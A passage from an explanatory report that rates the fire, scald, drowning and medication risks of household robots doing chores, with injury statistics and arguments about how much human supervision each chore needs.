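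A charging battery also fails the question about stopping. If a cell overheats badly enough, its own chemical reactions keep heating it and can set off the cells beside it. Unplugging the charger doesn't stop this process, called thermal runaway. Exponent (2026), a consultancy that sells battery testing, warns that a humanoid's pack may hold many times one kilowatt-hour, the threshold above which some standards treat a battery as large. NEO's pack is just under that threshold. Exponent adds that regulators haven't yet decided what a home needs, beyond an ordinary socket, to charge a high-energy robot safely.

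NFPA made safe charging the theme of its October 2026 campaign, according to PHCPPros' *Fire Prevention Week 2026 Focuses on Lithium-Ion Battery Charging Safety*. It had earlier advised people to charge devices on hard surfaces and unplug them once fully charged, according to International Fire and Safety Journal's *Fire Prevention Week 2025 to focus on lithium-ion battery safety*. A robot that plugs itself in could follow both rules more consistently than most phone owners do.

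### Hot drinks and medicine

Hot drinks are one of the most common causes of injury to small children, so carrying a cup of tea is a riskier chore to give a robot than it sounds. *652 Scald Burns in Children Under 3 Years* (Froehlich, Schomberg and colleagues, 2025) estimates that American children aged up to three suffered 125,133 scalds between 2013 and 2022, about 12,500 a year, most of them at home. Burns from grabbing or pulling things other than appliances rose by about 81% over the decade. OCFA, the fire authority for Orange County in California, cites about 12,000 emergency visits a year for scalds from cups and tableware, and more than half of the patients are children under five.

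*Comparison of accidental pediatric scald burns in a tertiary care center* reports that spills usually happen when a child gets in the way of an adult carrying something hot, or plays with the container. A robot would face the same hazards. It might watch the floor more steadily than a tired parent, but an emergency stop can't help once the tea has spilled. A screw-top flask would help more than a better walking controller, and it costs very little. A robot could reasonably carry drinks in one unsupervised, provided an adult opens the flask.

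Giving or taking medicine is a chore that people already do badly. *Therapeutic Medication Errors in the Non-Healthcare Facility Setting Associated with Hospital Admission* (Nuguri, Kistamgari and colleagues, 2026) says that American poison centres received reports of 361,402 unintentional medication errors in 2024, about 1,000 a day, including 46 deaths. It also covers 115,071 errors since 2000 that happened outside healthcare facilities and put someone in hospital. In 13.9% of these, someone took or gave a dose twice, and in 11.2% the medicine belonged to somebody else.

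A robot should be good at preventing those two mistakes, since it can log each dose and match the label to the patient's face. It would help less with the most common category, other incorrect doses (23.6%), if its instructions already contain the wrong amount. Handing over a pill also doesn't prove that anyone swallowed it. It makes sense for a pharmacist to pack each dose in advance, so that the robot only has to bring the right packet at the right time and call someone if it comes back unopened. A robot that chooses tablets from bottles needs a person to check every dose before the patient takes it.

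### Baking with a timer

Suppose the owner asks the robot to bake a lasagne. The robot first has to open the oven and check that it's empty, because a plastic tray left inside could melt or burn. It then puts the dish in, sets the oven to 200°C and the timer to 45 minutes, and closes the door. A timer that cuts the heat is much safer than one that only rings, because with the second kind the oven stays on until the robot comes back to turn it off.

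If an oven has a timer that cuts the heat, several things have to go wrong before a fire starts. Suppose, for illustration, that a household bakes 100 times a year, the robot fails to turn the oven off once in 100 times, and the timer fails once in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, the oven would stay on by mistake about once in 1,000 years in any one home. Even then, a working thermostat would hold it at 200°C, well below the roughly 300°C at which sugar caught fire in CPSC's pans, so a lasagne would dry out and slowly char.

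A fire could still start from grease on the heating element, a faulty thermostat or a tray the robot missed. According to older figures from the municipality of Newtown, PA, failure to clean caused 17% of home fires involving ovens or rotisseries, so a robot that wipes the oven clean removes part of the risk. The maker should also make sure the robot doesn't open the door to check on a smoking dish.

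Under these conditions, a person who is awake at home and on call is enough supervision. This is slightly looser than NFPA's advice to stay home and check regularly, but the timer justifies the difference. The robot should also leave the hot lasagne in the oven until someone is ready to eat, because it is safer there than in the robot's hands.

### Frying with and without a temperature limit

Suppose the robot pours oil into a pan on a plain electric cooker and turns the burner to high. After four minutes it leaves to answer the door and gets stuck in the hallway. The oil will ignite after about ten minutes of heating. If an adult elsewhere in the home looks in every ten minutes, the next check will come too late about four times in ten. Some of the other checks will come so close to ignition that the hot coil may ignite the oil even after the adult turns the burner off. Periodic checks are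 not enough, so somebody has to stay in the kitchen.

A control like Japan's, which shuts off the burner at about 250°C, stops the oil from heating long before it can ignite. Whether the adult checks after six minutes or twenty, the chicken will be undercooked but the oil won't have caught fire. The American requirement justifies less confidence. Its test lasts 30 minutes, so it doesn't cover what would happen to a forgotten pan in the second hour.

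Most of the remaining hazards come from the robot itself, such as knocking the pan or trying to carry hot oil to the sink. Frying with a temperature-limiting control therefore still calls for periodic checks by someone awake at home, and the robot should turn off the heat and leave the oil to cool where it is. Anyone who wants to relax the rating further should first find a way to keep the worktop clear around the burner.

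### Bathing a child

CPSC staff counted 348 deaths of American children under five in baths and bathing products between 2006 and 2010. Little was known about 83 of these deaths. In 83% of the other 265, a carer had left the child alone (120 cases) or with another child (99 cases).

In those 99 deaths, another small child was in the bathroom, but a small child can't recognise drowning or lift a baby out. A robot with good eyesight but weak or slippery hands would have much the same trouble lifting the baby. It might call for help sooner, but CPSC warns that young children can drown quickly in even a small amount of water. It tells carers to stay within arm's reach and to take the child with them if they have to leave.

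A thermostatic valve can limit how hot the bath water gets. This matters because, as *Preventing childhood scalds within the home* points out, bath scalds tend to cover more of the body than other scalds and more often put a child in hospital. No comparable device prevents drowning. Turning off the tap leaves the water in the tub, and a bath takes minutes to drain. If the robot stops moving, it may drop the baby or pin it. The only safe response is to lift the child out gently, so the robot must still work properly when something has gone wrong.

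The robot can still help by removing the carer's reasons for leaving the baby. Many of the carers in CPSC's bath-seat study had gone to fetch a towel, do a chore or use the phone. A robot could have fetched the towel, done the chore and brought the phone. Parents would lose that benefit if they started relying on the robot to watch the baby, so a maker would do well to have it refuse any request to do so.

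### An empty home, a sleeping one and an occupant with dementia

Some chores are safer in an empty home because the robot can't scald or trip anyone, or burn a child with the iron. Fire is more dangerous, because nobody is there to put a lid on the pan or ring the fire service. Folding, vacuuming and loading the dishwasher keep their ratings, but the dryer, the iron and the cooker should stay off while everyone is out.

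Baking is the hardest chore to judge. Ovens have a very low death rate, but that record comes largely from homes with somebody in them. The owner of a detached house might accept the remaining risk to the building, but someone in a flat would also be accepting it for the neighbours, and so has less justification for going out while the robot bakes.

When everyone in the home is asleep, they are at risk and can't act until something wakes them. According to NFPA Journal (2023), 19% of American home fires in 2016–2020 happened between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m., but they caused 48% of the deaths, which makes a night-time fire about four times as deadly as one during the rest of the day. All chores that use heat should therefore wait until morning, even baking with a timer. To prevent contact burns, however, Sydney Children's Hospitals Network's *Irons* (2019) suggests ironing while small children are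 asleep, which makes sense if an adult is still up.

Charging should also move to the daytime. At 1X's advertised quick-charging rate, NEO would fully charge in about 25 minutes, so it could top up between chores. But Exponent lists frequent fast charging among the conditions that have exposed new faults in e-bikes and electric cars. The best compromise is probably a slow charge in the early evening, near a working smoke alarm and away from exits.

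If the only person at home has dementia, the robot may have no supervisor. How much they can do varies from person to person and from day to day, so a robot shouldn't count them as on call. They may also step in partway through a chore and turn a knob back on or drink tea that is still too hot. Someone else has to be on call and close enough to come over, and chores that need someone present throughout should wait for a visit.

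However, refusing all help can be risky here, because the person may otherwise do the same chores alone. Nuguri and colleagues found that medication errors leading to hospital were most common among people over 69, at 55 per million in 2024 compared with 21 per million in the whole population. Pharmacist-packed doses may well be safer than a cupboard full of bottles if a robot brings them on time and a daughter or nurse gets an alert about any unopened packet. A robot could also warm food in a microwave while a locked switch prevents both the robot and the person from turning on the cooker. These ratings are based on judgement.

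### A stricter rule and a looser one

Some people would prefer a flat rule that robots may not use heat, handle blades or care for people unless a human is present. Anyone can understand this rule, a maker can build it into the robot, and it doesn't require trusting models that make mistakes such as putting tissue boxes on lit burners. It also suits machines with almost no track record in homes.

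The best objection to the rule is that it forbids some fairly safe chores and misses some riskier ones. It would forbid a robot to start a dishwasher, which heats water and which people routinely leave running, yet it doesn't cover charging a large battery in the hall. It also treats an oven with a timer like a pan of oil. A human who is present may be looking at a phone, so the rule could give an owner false confidence about frying while stopping them from getting help with much safer chores. The strict rule is right for bathing a child, but it should also require the adult to be within arm's reach.

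The looser position is to allow any chore the robot does more safely than a distracted person. Its supporters can fairly say that distracted people cook dinner now, and that holding robots to a higher standard could lead to deaths. If a robot left fewer pans on the heat than people do, requiring a human cook would cause more fires.

Nobody can yet show that a robot meets this standard, since demonstrating that it matches even the fire rate for ranges would take thousands of household-years. A robot that is safer each time it cooks may also cause more fires overall if it cooks more often. If a robot halves the chance of a fire each time it fries, but the household fries three times as often because nobody has to stand at the stove, fires go up by half. The comparison also leaves out a distracted person using a cooker with a temperature-limiting control, who may be safer than a robot using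 a plain cooker.

The looser rule is most convincing where a robot would replace an existing danger, as with the cupboard of medicine bottles. Where the robot creates a new risk for someone who gets nothing from it, the rule is least convincing. A neighbour upstairs has no reason to accept a robot frying in an empty flat merely because its owner would have been careless too. If the owner wouldn't have been frying at all while at work, there is no careless human cooking to compare with the robot's.
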